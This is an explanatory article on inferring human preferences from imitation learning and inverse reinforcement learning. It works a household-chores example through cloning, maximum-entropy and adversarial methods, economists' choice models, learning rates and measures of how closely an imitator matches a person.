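# Inferring human preferences from how closely imitation matches the order of people's actions

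## Preferences, choices and the order in which people act

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from records of a person doing it. The trained program, called the imitator, may drive a car or pick a route across town much as the person would. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses the same kind of record but tries to infer what the person wanted and express it in numbers. Both raise the question of what an observer learns about a person's wants when a program reproduces the person's actions in the same order.

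A program can learn to copy what people do without a theory of what they want. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) alongside its older counterpart in economics. They class imitation learning as ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from many pairs of situation and action and need not assume that the person acts well. Imitation may be enough while conditions stay the same, but Rawat and Rust use Danish car tax to show where it falls short. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, so past purchases reveal little about what Danes would do under a lower one. Economists therefore estimated what buyers want from a car and used those preferences to predict their choices under other taxes. They calculated that a lower tax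 on new cars and a higher one on petrol would benefit most citizens, raise tax revenue and reduce carbon emissions. IRL offers the same kind of benefit. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on those estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

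### Two senses of "order"

Suppose a person does three jobs after dinner: washing the dishes (D), sweeping the floor (S) and taking out the rubbish (R). The sweepings go into the rubbish bag, so the person must sweep before taking out the rubbish. This allows three of the six possible orders: DSR, SDR and SRD. Over ten evenings, the person does DSR seven times, SDR twice and SRD once.

Each of these sequences is an action order, the order in which the person performs the steps of the task. A preference ordering is a ranking of options from most to least wanted. Anyone in the kitchen can write down the action order, but an observer has to infer the preference ordering. The two are easy to confuse because English uses the word "order" for both. A person may wash the dishes first because they enjoy it or because they hate it and want it over with, so the fact that the dishes came first doesn't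 show that the person likes them best.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y", over a stated set of options that usually exclude one another. The person does all three jobs every evening but can follow only one of the three sequences, so the ranking here is of whole evenings, perhaps DSR above SDR above SRD. What the person thinks of each job on its own is a separate question.

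Theorists usually require such a ranking to be complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, the person either ranks one above the other or holds them equal. Transitivity means that someone who likes tea at least as well as coffee, and coffee at least as well as cocoa, also likes tea at least as well as cocoa. Real people's preferences can violate both requirements. The encyclopedia gives the well-known example of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker might hold each cup equal to the next but still clearly prefer the first to the last. A complete and transitive ordering is therefore an idealisation, even before a program tries to recover one.

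### From wants to actions

IRL takes its terms from Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of step-by-step choice under uncertainty. A state is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. In the kitchen example, it is the list of jobs the person has finished. An action is something the person can do in a given state. At the start the person can wash dishes or sweep, and after washing the dishes they can only sweep.

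A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Only two states in the example leave the person any choice. At the start, the person chose the dishes on seven evenings and sweeping on three. After sweeping first, the person did the dishes next on two evenings and the rubbish on one. A policy with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at the start, and of 2/3 and 1/3 after sweeping first, gives 0.7 for DSR, 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.2 for SDR, and 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.1 for SRD. It therefore reproduces the record exactly without specifying what the person wants.

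The reward function attaches a number to each state and action to represent how much the person wants it. A commuter's might give minus one for every minute in traffic and plus five for a road along the river. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who introduced IRL in 2000, called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. With a driver's reward function, a program could work out what to do on a road the driver doesn't know, which the driver's policy wouldn't cover.

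Rewards arrive at different times, and many people would rather have a treat today than the same treat next week. Discounting captures this. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a number β between 0 and 1, so a sequence with rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the total value

r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

When chance is involved, the person aims for the highest expected total. Suppose clean dishes are worth 10 to the person, the other two jobs are worth nothing, and β is 0.9. Then DSR is worth 10, SDR 9 and SRD 8.1, so a single preference and some impatience are enough to rank all three evenings.

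The reward function alone does not produce the behaviour. A person with these rewards who always took the best option would do DSR ten evenings out of ten. Getting from a reward function to actions also requires a decision rule, which is how the person turns wants into actions, mistakes included. Two shoppers with the same taste in jam may go home with different jars because one compares every jar on the shelf and the other takes the first that will do. Rawat and Rust use "decision rule" as another name for a policy. Discussing preferences requires separate names, because a policy describes what the person does, while a decision rule connects those actions to what the person wants.

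The seven, two and one might then reflect lapses. Economists who work on these models more often assume that the person always takes the best option but sees things the observer does not. Perhaps there was broken glass on the floor on the three evenings that began with the broom.

### What a preference is

Economists and philosophers disagree about what a preference is, and how much a match could ever show depends on who is right.

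One tradition identifies preference with a pattern in choice. It began with a 1938 article in *Economica* by the economist Paul Samuelson, who complained that utility had lost its standing as a psychological concept and could now explain behaviour only in a circular way. Samuelson proposed to start again from choices, "dropping off the last vestiges of the utility analysis", and his approach became known as revealed preference theory. Beck (2024), a critic of the theory, describes its core in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* as the view that "preferences are just patterns in choice-behavior". On this view, to say that Ann prefers red wine to white is to say that she would choose red in certain circumstances where white was available. The view appeals partly because choices are most of the evidence economists have, and if preferences are choices, economists don't have to make a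 risky inference from one to the other. It is hard to tell how many economists seriously hold the view. The encyclopedia reports that they have largely not followed Samuelson that far, while Beck finds that the theory still has considerable influence among them and that several philosophers have recently defended it.

On the other conception, a preference is a state of mind that causes choice together with belief. Hausman (2012), in *Preferences, Decision Theory, and Consequentialism*, takes preferences to be total subjective comparative evaluations, in which a person ranks the options by everything that bears on the choice for that person, and denies that either choice or expected advantage can define preference. Because choice also depends on belief, it may not reflect the person's ranking. Beck repeats a case from the philosopher Johanna Thoma in which Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi,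 thinking it is avocado. Someone who concluded that Sam likes wasabi by the spoonful would make bad predictions about what Sam will eat next. Choices can also hide motives, as in the economist Amartya Sen's story of a polite dinner guest, which Dietrich and List (2016) retell in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*. At home the guest takes larger apples over smaller ones. At the party the guest takes the medium apple when offered a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small apple when the large one has gone. No ranking of apples fits both party choices. Either good manners or a wish for approval would explain them, and the choices alone aren't enough to tell which it was.

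Suppose an imitator matched the person in the kitchen perfectly. On the choice-pattern view, there would be nothing left to learn about the person's preferences, provided the match covered the whole pattern. Ten evenings are only a sample of that pattern, which also includes what the person would do on evenings that never came, such as one with no hot water. The imitator would also have the person's preferences, in the only sense this view allows. Those who take preferences to be states of mind resist this conclusion. According to the encyclopedia, they distinguish humans, who choose on the basis of preferences, from machines, whose behaviour can merely be described in those terms.

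Even on the choice-pattern view, someone still has to turn the record of choices into a ranking, and the textbook method does this badly here. In the simplest construction that the encyclopedia describes, X is at least as good as Y if the person chooses X from some set that also contains Y. The person in the kitchen chose each of the three orders on some evening when the other two were available, so each order counts as at least as good as the others, and the person comes out as indifferent among all three. This construction ignores the fact that the person chose one order seven times, another twice and the third once. Converting those frequencies into strength of preference requires a further rule, which the choices do not supply.

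On the mental-state view, a perfect match is evidence about a person's preference, and it can be good evidence. Dietrich and List describe the favourable case, in which there is no risk and the person's choices from every set of options satisfy the usual consistency conditions. Exactly one preference ordering then yields those choices. But treating that ordering as the person's preference assumes that people choose what they most want. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine someone who has clear desires but, through some fault or a bad rule of thumb, acts to satisfy them as little as possible. The choices are perfectly consistent, so an economist could fit a ranking to them without error, but it would be the reverse of the person's real ranking. In their less extreme case, a decision maker receives the files of candidates A and B,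 piled alphabetically, and picks A without looking inside either file because they like the top of the pile. An observer might wrongly infer that they prefer candidate A.

Dietrich and List trace much of the dispute to a confusion between the evidence for a theory and its content. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, someone can accept that choices are the only evidence of a preference and still hold that the preference is something else. On their account, a state counts as a preference because of the part it plays in motivating action, so it need not be anything in particular in the brain. This seems the better way to understand the question about imitators. People who ask what the person in the kitchen wants are looking for an answer that would still be true if the kitchen changed, or if the person had been wrong about what was in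 the jar.

### From a match to a preference

The step from a match to a preference then needs five premises.

1. The imitator matches the person on a measure that matters.
2. The match comes from the person's preference, and not from constraint or habit.
3. Only one preference fits the behaviour.
4. The assumed decision rule is the person's own.
5. A near match is near enough: a small error about the behaviour means at most a small error about the preference.

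If all five hold, the preference ordering inferred from the match is the person's own, or close to it. Someone who holds the choice-pattern view can assume less. On that view, a settled habit of starting with the dishes is a preference because it is a pattern in choice, and there is no hidden ranking that an assumed decision rule could get wrong. Constraints still matter, because starting with the dishes is a choice only if the person could have started with something else.

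All five can fail in the kitchen example. A program that does DSR every evening matches the person's order seven times in ten. A program that draws its order at random, in the proportions seven, two and one, reproduces the person's frequencies exactly but matches the person's order on a given evening with a probability of only 0.54 (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²). Which program is the closer match depends on whether we measure agreement on each evening or overall frequencies. Both programs also put sweeping before the rubbish on all ten evenings, as the person does, but that agreement comes entirely from the rule about the sweepings.

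The same record of actions can fit different preferences. Someone who enjoys washing up and someone who wants it over with may leave identical records. A reward function that is zero everywhere also fits them, since, as The Gradient points out, it makes every policy optimal. The inference depends just as much on the decision rule. If someone chooses DSR on seven evenings in ten, they could have a mild preference for it, or a strong one but often be distracted.

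The last premise matters in practice. A program that reproduces DSR and SDR faithfully but never does SRD goes wrong on one evening in ten. If guests are due that evening and the person wants the floor clean and the rubbish gone before they arrive, the program fails on the only evening when the order matters to the person.

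## Copying behaviour and inferring the reward behind it

A program that copies a person's actions may behave the same way as one that pursues a reward inferred from those actions. But only inferring the reward produces anything like a preference, and it relies on assumptions that are not in the record of actions.

### Copying the next action

Behavioural cloning is the most direct form of imitation learning. It treats each moment in the record as a question with a known answer, where the question is the state and the answer is what the person did next. An evening of dishes, sweeping, rubbish (DSR) supplies three such pairs: with nothing done, wash the dishes; with the dishes done, sweep; with both done, take out the rubbish. Training then adjusts the policy to make the recorded actions as probable as possible. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement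 Learning*, give the usual loss, which is the number that training tries to make small. For one demonstration it is the negative log-likelihood

−Σₜ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

where π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the policy gives to the action the person took at step t. An action that the policy treats as certain adds nothing to the loss, and one that it treats as nearly impossible adds a great deal.

The policy from the kitchen example gives DSR a probability of 0.7, SDR 0.2 and SRD 0.1. Its loss is 0.36 on a DSR evening, 1.61 on an SDR evening and 2.30 on the SRD evening, for an average of 0.80 over the ten evenings. No policy has a lower average loss on this record. A policy that picked among the three orders at random would average 1.10.

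The loss has no term for what the person is trying to achieve. If an expert, a beginner and someone following orders left the same record, all three would yield the same clone. The clone therefore summarises the behaviour, and any conclusion about what the person wants has to draw on something besides the clone.

Cloning has more trouble with situations that the record does not cover. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) included a comparison program that repeated the expert's action in any state that appeared in the expert's demonstrations and acted at random everywhere else. Practical systems generalise from similar states instead, but they still rely on the assumption that states that look similar call for similar actions. Abbeel and Ng give the example of motorway driving, where replaying an expert's path would fail because the traffic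 is different every time.

### Ng and Russell's problem

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell start from observed behaviour, assume that it is optimal, and ask which reward function it optimises. This is useful partly because people often can't write down the reward for something they do well. Abbeel and Ng, for example, could both drive, but did not believe they could confidently specify a reward function for "driving well". In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior* (2024), Parr asks students what they are optimising when they ride a bicycle.

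The first step is to work out what a reward function must be like for the observed policy to be optimal. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition in a few lines for rewards that depend only on the state. The value of an action is then the reward of the current state plus the discounted value of whatever state comes next. The current state's reward is the same whichever action the person takes, so it drops out of the comparison. The policy is optimal exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action a,

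Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, V(s′) is the value of being in s′ and following the policy from there, and π(s) is the person's own action. The formula means that the person's action leads, on average, to states at least as good as those any other action would lead to. The values are weighted sums of the unknown rewards, so each condition is a linear inequality, and standard software can solve large systems of them.

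Many reward functions satisfy all the inequalities, including one that is zero everywhere. Ng and Russell therefore choose one that makes the observed policy outperform the alternatives by as much as possible. Rawat and Rust report a later result showing that this choice amounts to assuming in advance that most rewards are zero. The inferred reward therefore reflects the analyst's preference for simple rewards as well as the person's behaviour.

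A strict assumption of optimal behaviour implies that the person in the kitchen is indifferent among the three orders, as does the textbook construction of revealed preference. Real demonstrations contain a lot of this kind of variation, and researchers have tried to use it in much of the later work.

### Matching features

Abbeel and Ng made the problem more manageable by describing each state with a list of features. For a driver these might be whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features, with unknown weights w. For any policy π, they add up how much of each feature it can expect to accumulate, discounting later steps, and call the resulting list μ(π) the policy's feature expectations. The value of the policy is then

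w · μ(π)

that is, each feature total times its weight, all added together. It follows that two policies with the same feature expectations are worth the same to the person, whatever the weights are. If the two lists differ by at most ε, the values also differ by at most ε, provided that the sizes of the weights add up to no more than one.

Their algorithm looks for a policy with nearly the same feature expectations as the expert:

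1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the expert outperforms every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is at most ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

At the end, the program mixes the collected policies by picking one at random at the start of each run, with probabilities that bring the average features close to the expert's.

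Abbeel and Ng prove that the loop ends after a limited number of rounds and calculate how many demonstrations are sufficient. With k features, a discount factor β and an accepted failure probability δ, the number is

2k / (ε(1 − β))² × log(2k/δ)

For ten features, an error of up to a tenth of the largest possible total reward, and a 5 per cent chance of failure, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations. Far fewer may be enough in practice, because the formula covers the worst case. If the person also cares about something the features leave out, the program's shortfall grows at most in proportion to the size of the omission.

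This guarantee covers performance but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng write that their algorithm "does not necessarily recover the underlying reward function correctly". Step 2 uses the weights only to find the next policy, and the proof works whether or not they resemble the expert's. A program can therefore do as well as the person by the person's own standards without anyone knowing what those standards are.

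### Maximum entropy

Different behaviours can match the same feature averages. Suppose the kitchen has a single feature, "dishes first", which is 1 for DSR and 0 for SDR and SRD, and the person's average is 0.7. A program matches it by doing DSR on seven evenings in ten, and on the other three it can do SDR every time, SRD every time or any mixture. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves the ambiguity by choosing the distribution with the most entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the matched features allow. This avoids favouring any path more than matching requires.

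The formula for this distribution takes only a little calculus. Write ζ for a path (here, one order of the jobs), f(ζ) for its feature totals and f̃ for the average totals in the record. The task is to maximise

−Σ P(ζ) log P(ζ)

while the probabilities sum to one and the expected features Σ P(ζ) f(ζ) equal f̃. The method of Lagrange multipliers attaches a multiplier to each constraint, η for the sum and θ for the features. Setting the derivative with respect to each P(ζ) to zero gives

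−log P(ζ) − 1 + θ·f(ζ) + η = 0

so log P(ζ) is θ·f(ζ) plus a constant. Hence

P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), where Z(θ) = Σ exp(θ·f(ζ))

The multipliers θ now serve as reward weights. Paths with equal reward are equally probable, and each extra unit of reward multiplies a path's probability by about 2.7. This is softmax choice, a decision rule in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always.

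It remains to find θ. The average log-likelihood of the record is

L(θ) = θ·f̃ − log Z(θ)

The derivative of log Z(θ) is Σ f(ζ) exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ), which is the model's expected feature total. The gradient is therefore

∇L(θ) = f̃ − Σ P(ζ) f(ζ)

or observed features minus expected features. If the person shows more of a feature than the model expects, the program raises that feature's weight, and if less, it lowers it. L has a single peak, where the gradient is zero and the two sides are equal.

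In the kitchen, DSR has reward w and the other two orders have reward 0. The model's probability of starting with the dishes is exp(w)/(exp(w) + 2). At w = 0 this is 0.33, well short of the observed 0.7, so the weight has to rise. At w = 1 it is 0.58, and at w = 2 it is 0.79, which is too high. Solving

exp(w)/(exp(w) + 2) = 0.7

gives exp(w) = 14/3 and w of about 1.54. The model then gives DSR a probability of 0.70 and the other orders 0.15 each.

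The agreement at 0.70 is not evidence that this person likes to start with the dishes, because the method sets the weight so that the two numbers agree. If the person had started with the dishes on only two evenings in ten, the weight would have been −0.69 and the agreement just as perfect. Ziebart and colleagues present this as a strength, since the features match no matter what weights the person is really acting on. But it also means that a match on the fitted features can't confirm those weights.

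A different feature shows this more clearly. Suppose the analyst had picked "rubbish last", which is true of DSR and SDR and describes nine of the ten evenings. The fitted weight is then 1.50, and the match on the chosen feature is again exact.

| Fitted features | Weights | DSR | SDR | SRD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dishes first | 1.54 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Rubbish last | 1.50 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
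| Both | 1.25 and 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| The person's record | | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The two single-feature models imply different preferences. "Dishes first" makes DSR the favourite and ties the other orders for second place, while "rubbish last" ties DSR and SDR for first. They can be compared on the part of the record that neither was fitted to. "Dishes first" comes within 0.05 on every order, whereas "rubbish last" is out by 0.25 on both DSR and SDR, which is some evidence for "dishes first". A model with both features fits perfectly, but two weights can reproduce any split among three orders that the person sometimes follows, so no data are left to test the model.

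The weight also depends on where the softmax applies. Ziebart and colleagues apply it to whole paths, but some earlier methods applied it to each action in turn. They illustrate the difference with three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch of road. A driver choosing among whole routes takes each a third of the time, while a driver choosing at each junction takes the separate route half the time. The kitchen example has the same structure, because SDR and SRD share their first step. With the softmax at each step, the equation becomes exp(w)/(exp(w) + 1) = 0.7, and w is 0.85 instead of 1.54. The predicted probabilities are still 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, so two analysts could have imitators that behave identically and still report quite different strengths of preference.

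We can list every path for three jobs, but a city has too many. Ziebart and colleagues modelled the roads around Pittsburgh as more than 300,000 segments and described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of motorway and number of hard left turns. Their program works backwards from the destination, adding up the exponentiated rewards of all the ways to finish from each segment, which gives the probability of each turn. It then works forwards from the start to calculate how often a driver would use each segment under the model. Those frequencies give the expected feature counts, which are used to compute the gradient. The data came from 25 taxi drivers over twelve weeks, and the fitted model predicted their routes better than the rival methods did.

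This version is exact only when the result of each action is certain. Rawat and Rust explain that when results depend on chance, entropy over whole paths also includes the environment's randomness, which makes the modelled person look too fond of risk. A 2010 revision by Ziebart and others includes only the randomness in the person's choices.

### Adversarial imitation

Someone still has to choose the features. In 2016 Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced a method that compares behaviour without a fixed list of features. It trains two programs together, the policy and a discriminator. The discriminator receives a state and an action and estimates the probability that they came from the person. The policy receives reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the person, and the discriminator then trains again on the policy's new behaviour. The method needs only samples of behaviour,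 not a model of the environment.

Rawat and Rust give the formula for the best possible discriminator. If the person visits a given state and action with discounted frequency d_E and the policy does so with frequency d_π, the output is

d_E / (d_E + d_π)

When the two frequencies agree everywhere, the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Once the imitator is perfect, the discriminator therefore treats all actions alike and contains no information about what the person wants. Before then, the training signal varies, but it mixes what the person wants with how the environment works.

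In 2018, Justin Fu and colleagues tried to separate the reward from the advantage of being in a particular state by giving each its own part of the discriminator. Rawat and Rust describe a test with a simulated four-legged ant that lost the use of two legs after training. The policy from plain adversarial imitation failed completely, while an agent trained on the separated reward found a way to crawl. This is good evidence that a reward can carry over where a copied policy does not. The accompanying proof is narrower because it requires an environment without chance and a reward that depends only on the state. Rawat and Rust note that economic applications rarely meet those conditions.

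### The economists' route to the same formulas

Economists used these formulas before computer scientists took up IRL. In the field of dynamic discrete choice, they estimate preferences from sequences of choices among a limited number of options. In 1987, Rust, one of the survey's two authors, extended Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of single choices to sequences.

In Rust's model, Q(a) is the value of action a as far as the observer can tell, including the value of what it leads to. The person also sees a private shock ε(a), which might be a sore back or a good programme on the radio, and picks the action with the largest Q(a) + ε(a). Rust assumed that the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that makes the sums easy. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out the steps. The probability that action k comes out best is the chance that its total equals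 x and every other total falls below x, added up over all x. Apart from a constant shift that cancels, this is

∫ exp(Q(k) − x) exp(−S exp(−x)) dx = exp(Q(k)) / S, where S = Σ exp(Q(a))

This is the softmax again. When the shocks average zero, the expected value of the best option is log S, so a choice between two equally good options is worth log 2 more than one alone. In the kitchen example, sweeping first leaves two possible orders and washing up first leaves one. If the person does not discount future rewards within the evening, sweeping first is worth log 2 and washing up first is worth w. The probability of washing up first is then exp(w)/(exp(w) + 2), as before.

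Kang proves that, with matching scales, the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model always give the same values, policy and distribution of trajectories, so no record of states and actions can show which is correct. The models still explain the three evenings that began with the broom differently. In the economists' model, sweeping first was the best choice on those evenings, whereas the maximum-entropy model assumes that the person places some value on randomness itself. Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why anyone would. They add that one early Bayesian version of IRL treats such departures as errors. An observer who wants to know whether those evenings went well for the person needs information from outside the record.

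According to Rawat and Rust, economists infer rewards mainly to predict and evaluate the effects of policies that nobody has tried, whereas IRL researchers do so mainly to automate complex behaviour such as driving. An engineer whose car drives well has succeeded even if the reward weights are nothing like a human driver's, but an economist who recommends a new tax needs the weights to be right wherever the tax changes people's choices.

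### Why infer a reward when copying would do

The usual reason is that the world changes, as it would for Danish car buyers under a new tax. Arora and Doshi (2021), in *A survey of inverse reinforcement learning*, argue that even a small change, such as noisier results from the same actions, can make a learned policy useless. Suppose the person in the kitchen gets a cat, which needs feeding after dinner. There are now twelve possible orders, three of which begin with the dishes. The clone has no record of any evening with a cat, but the reward model, with its weight of 1.54, predicts that the person will start with the dishes on 14/23 of evenings, or about 61 per cent. This could be wrong, because it assumes that the person doesn't mind when the cat eats, but a week of evenings would begin to test it.

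Rawat and Rust cite two larger tests of this kind, in which economists estimated a model from the control group of a field experiment and then accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. One, from 2026, studied readers of serial fiction and used an adversarial method like the one Fu and colleagues developed. Accurate predictions like these support the inferred preferences much more strongly than a match on the fitted data, because the model was not fitted to the treatment group's behaviour.

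The other reason is to judge whether people are better or worse off, which a clone doesn't measure. Suppose the hot water comes on late one evening, so the dishes can't come first. On the economists' reading, with the weight of 1.54, the expected value of the evening falls from log(exp(1.54) + 2), or 1.90, to log 2, or 0.69. The loss of 1.20, on the same scale as the weight, is smaller than 1.54 because the person would have swept first anyway on three evenings in ten. If those evenings were mistakes, the person got the 1.54 on only seven evenings in ten, so the average loss is 1.08.

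### How fast IRL learns

Demonstrations are expensive, so it matters how quickly the error shrinks as their number n grows. Under earlier guarantees for IRL, the error in the imitator's behaviour fell in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it took four times as many demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error falls in proportion to 1/n, so twice as many are enough. They measure the error by how far the imitator's distribution of whole trajectories is from the person's, beyond the gap that would remain even with the best weights. The squared error in the weights falls at the same rate, counting errors more heavily if they alter behaviour more. No method can improve on this rate for the weights by more than logarithmic factors when the results of actions are deterministic and some choice of weights reproduces the person's behaviour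 exactly.

With one feature, as in the kitchen, the typical error in w is roughly 1/√(0.21n), where n is the number of evenings and 0.21 is the variance of the feature (0.7 × 0.3). Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many evenings. Ten evenings give a weight of 1.54 with a typical error of about 0.69, and a hundred would reduce the error to about 0.22. After ten evenings, an observer can be fairly sure that the weight is positive but can't say much about its size.

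Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour point out that cloning reaches the same 1/n rate as IRL when a similarly small set of features describes the policy directly, so inferring a reward is not inherently quicker than copying. On statistical grounds, they favour IRL when the reward is simple but the resulting policy is complicated, and cloning when the policy is simple but no reward under consideration would produce it. Their guarantee for IRL still holds in the second case, but the estimate then converges to the best-fitting weights, which need not correspond to anything the person wants.

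*Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also proves convergence rates for a reward that the theory selects. It first estimates the policy, much as cloning does, and then uses a least-squares rule to choose one of the many rewards that fit. More data brings the estimate closer to the chosen reward, but no amount of data from the same setting can show whether that reward is the person's own.

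Data from other settings can help identify the reward. Earlier work showed that a reward will carry over to new environments if the demonstrations come from environments that work in sufficiently different ways. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask which environments to choose when demonstrations are hard to collect. Their method first cycles through all the available environments to get a reliable estimate, then picks whichever should most reduce the remaining uncertainty about the reward. They prove a learning rate that doesn't depend on the number of available environments, and in their experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations. For the person in the kitchen, a useful second environment would be a house where the sweepings go straight out of the back door. The rubbish could then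 go out before the sweeping, so the person would have six orders to choose from instead of three.

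## Measuring how closely an imitator matches a person

Inferring a preference from a match assumes that the imitator matches the person on a measure that matters. Different measures can rank the same imitators in opposite orders, even when the task is only three household jobs. For example, we can compare three imitators of the person in the kitchen. The random imitator picks with equal probability among the jobs the person could do next. The dishes-first imitator washes up at the first opportunity, so when it chooses every job itself, it does DSR every evening. The maximum-entropy imitator is the earlier model with the single feature "dishes first", which gives DSR a probability of 0.70 and the other two orders 0.15 each.

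### Scoring actions and orders

Next-action accuracy is how often an imitator, placed in each situation the person was in, picks what the person did next. Ten evenings contain thirty actions, and the random imitator gets 78 per cent of them right on average, although it uses no information about the person. Its score is high because the person had no choice about 17 of the thirty actions. On the 13 free choices, it is right half the time. The dishes-first imitator gets 87 per cent of all the actions right, and 69 per cent of the free ones.

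Exact-sequence match measures how often the imitator gets the whole evening in the right order. The random imitator does DSR on half its evenings, because washing up first leaves only one possible order, and each of the others on a quarter. Its chance of a match is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25, or 42.5 per cent. The dishes-first imitator scores 70 per cent. This measure gives no partial credit, so an imitated long drive that differs by one side street scores the same as one that ends in the wrong town.

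Kendall's tau does give partial credit. It takes every pair of jobs and checks whether the two sequences put them in the same order:

tau = (agreeing pairs − disagreeing pairs) / all pairs

Tau is 1 for identical sequences and −1 for reversed ones. DSR and SDR differ only in the order of dishes and sweeping, so two of the three pairs match and tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 1/3. DSR and SRD differ in the order of two pairs, so their tau is −1/3. Averaged over the person's evenings, tau is 0.47 for the random imitator and 0.73 for the dishes-first imitator. Excluding sweeping and rubbish, the only pair whose order is fixed, lowers these averages to 0.20 and 0.60.

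Tau only works when both sequences contain the same items, which two routes across a city rarely do. Edit distance can compare sequences with different items, because it counts the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. In the kitchen example, any two of the three orders are two edits apart, so edit distance is no more informative than exact match. If a swap of adjacent items counts as one edit, SRD is again further from DSR than SDR is.

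### Scoring probabilities and frequencies

The measures so far compare one sequence with another. Negative log-likelihood instead uses the probability that the imitator gave to what the person did. The random imitator's loss averages 0.90 per evening and the maximum-entropy imitator's averages 0.82. The person's own variation makes 0.80 the lowest possible average. (The 1.10 given earlier was for a policy that picks evenly among whole orders, whereas the random imitator picks evenly at each step.) The dishes-first imitator has an infinite loss because it gives zero probability to what the person did on three evenings. If it instead gave 0.98 to DSR and 0.01 to each of the other two orders, its loss would fall to 1.40, still much worse than the random imitator's.

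Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the part of the loss above the floor. If p is the person's probability for an order and q the imitator's, it is

Σ p log(p/q)

which comes to 0.10 for the random imitator and 0.02 for the maximum-entropy one. Swapping p and q gives a different measure. The original version penalises an imitator heavily for leaving out things the person does, while the swapped version penalises it for doing things the person wouldn't do. The dishes-first imitator never does anything out of character, so its swapped divergence is only 0.36.

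Another approach compares how often the imitator and the person reach each state, as adversarial imitation does. After one job, the person has done the dishes on 70 per cent of evenings. After two jobs, the person has done both the dishes and the floor on 90 per cent. The random imitator reaches those states on 50 and 75 per cent of evenings, and the dishes-first imitator reaches both on every evening.

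The table adds the earlier program that draws its order at random in the person's own proportions, here called the frequency copy.

| Measure | Random | Dishes-first | Maximum entropy | Frequency copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next actions right | 78% | 87% | 81% | 82% |
| Whole orders right | 42.5% | 70% | 53.5% | 54% |
| Average tau | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.90 | infinite | 0.82 | 0.80 |
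| KL divergence | 0.10 | infinite | 0.02 | 0 |
| Gap in state frequency after one job | 20 points | 30 points | 0 | 0 |
| Gap in state frequency after two jobs | 15 points | 10 points | 5 points | 0 |

The dishes-first imitator scores highest in every row that counts correct answers, because always predicting the most likely order gets the most answers right. It scores far worse on likelihood, where the frequency copy is perfect. This difference matters for inferring how the person ranks the orders below their first choice. The dishes-first imitator's evenings don't show whether the person would rather do SDR or SRD, while the frequency copy's evenings at least show which one the person does more often.

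An imitator can score perfectly on frequencies and still be wrong about individual people or occasions. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) studies "digital twins", language models that use a large amount of information about a person to answer questions as that person would. It points out that if simulated answers match the human distribution exactly, they still match it after being shuffled among the people, even though the shuffled answers contain no information about any individual. In the paper's reconstruction of 12 behavioural studies, twins could reproduce average effects while revealing little about who differed from the average. Similarly, if a person sweeps first only when there is broken glass on the floor, the frequency copy still sweeps first on three evenings in ten, but usually on the wrong ones.

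### Baselines and ceilings

A score of 78 per cent means little until we know what ignorance would score and what the best possible imitator would score. The baseline is the match that an imitator reaches without knowing the person's preference. The ceiling is the best match that the person's own variability allows. A normalised score uses both:

(score − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Normalising puts the measures on one scale, but they can still give the same imitator different scores. For whole orders in the kitchen, the baseline is 42.5 per cent and the ceiling is 70 per cent, so the maximum-entropy imitator's 53.5 per cent becomes 0.40. On negative log-likelihood, with a baseline of 0.90 and a floor of 0.80, the same imitator scores 0.83.

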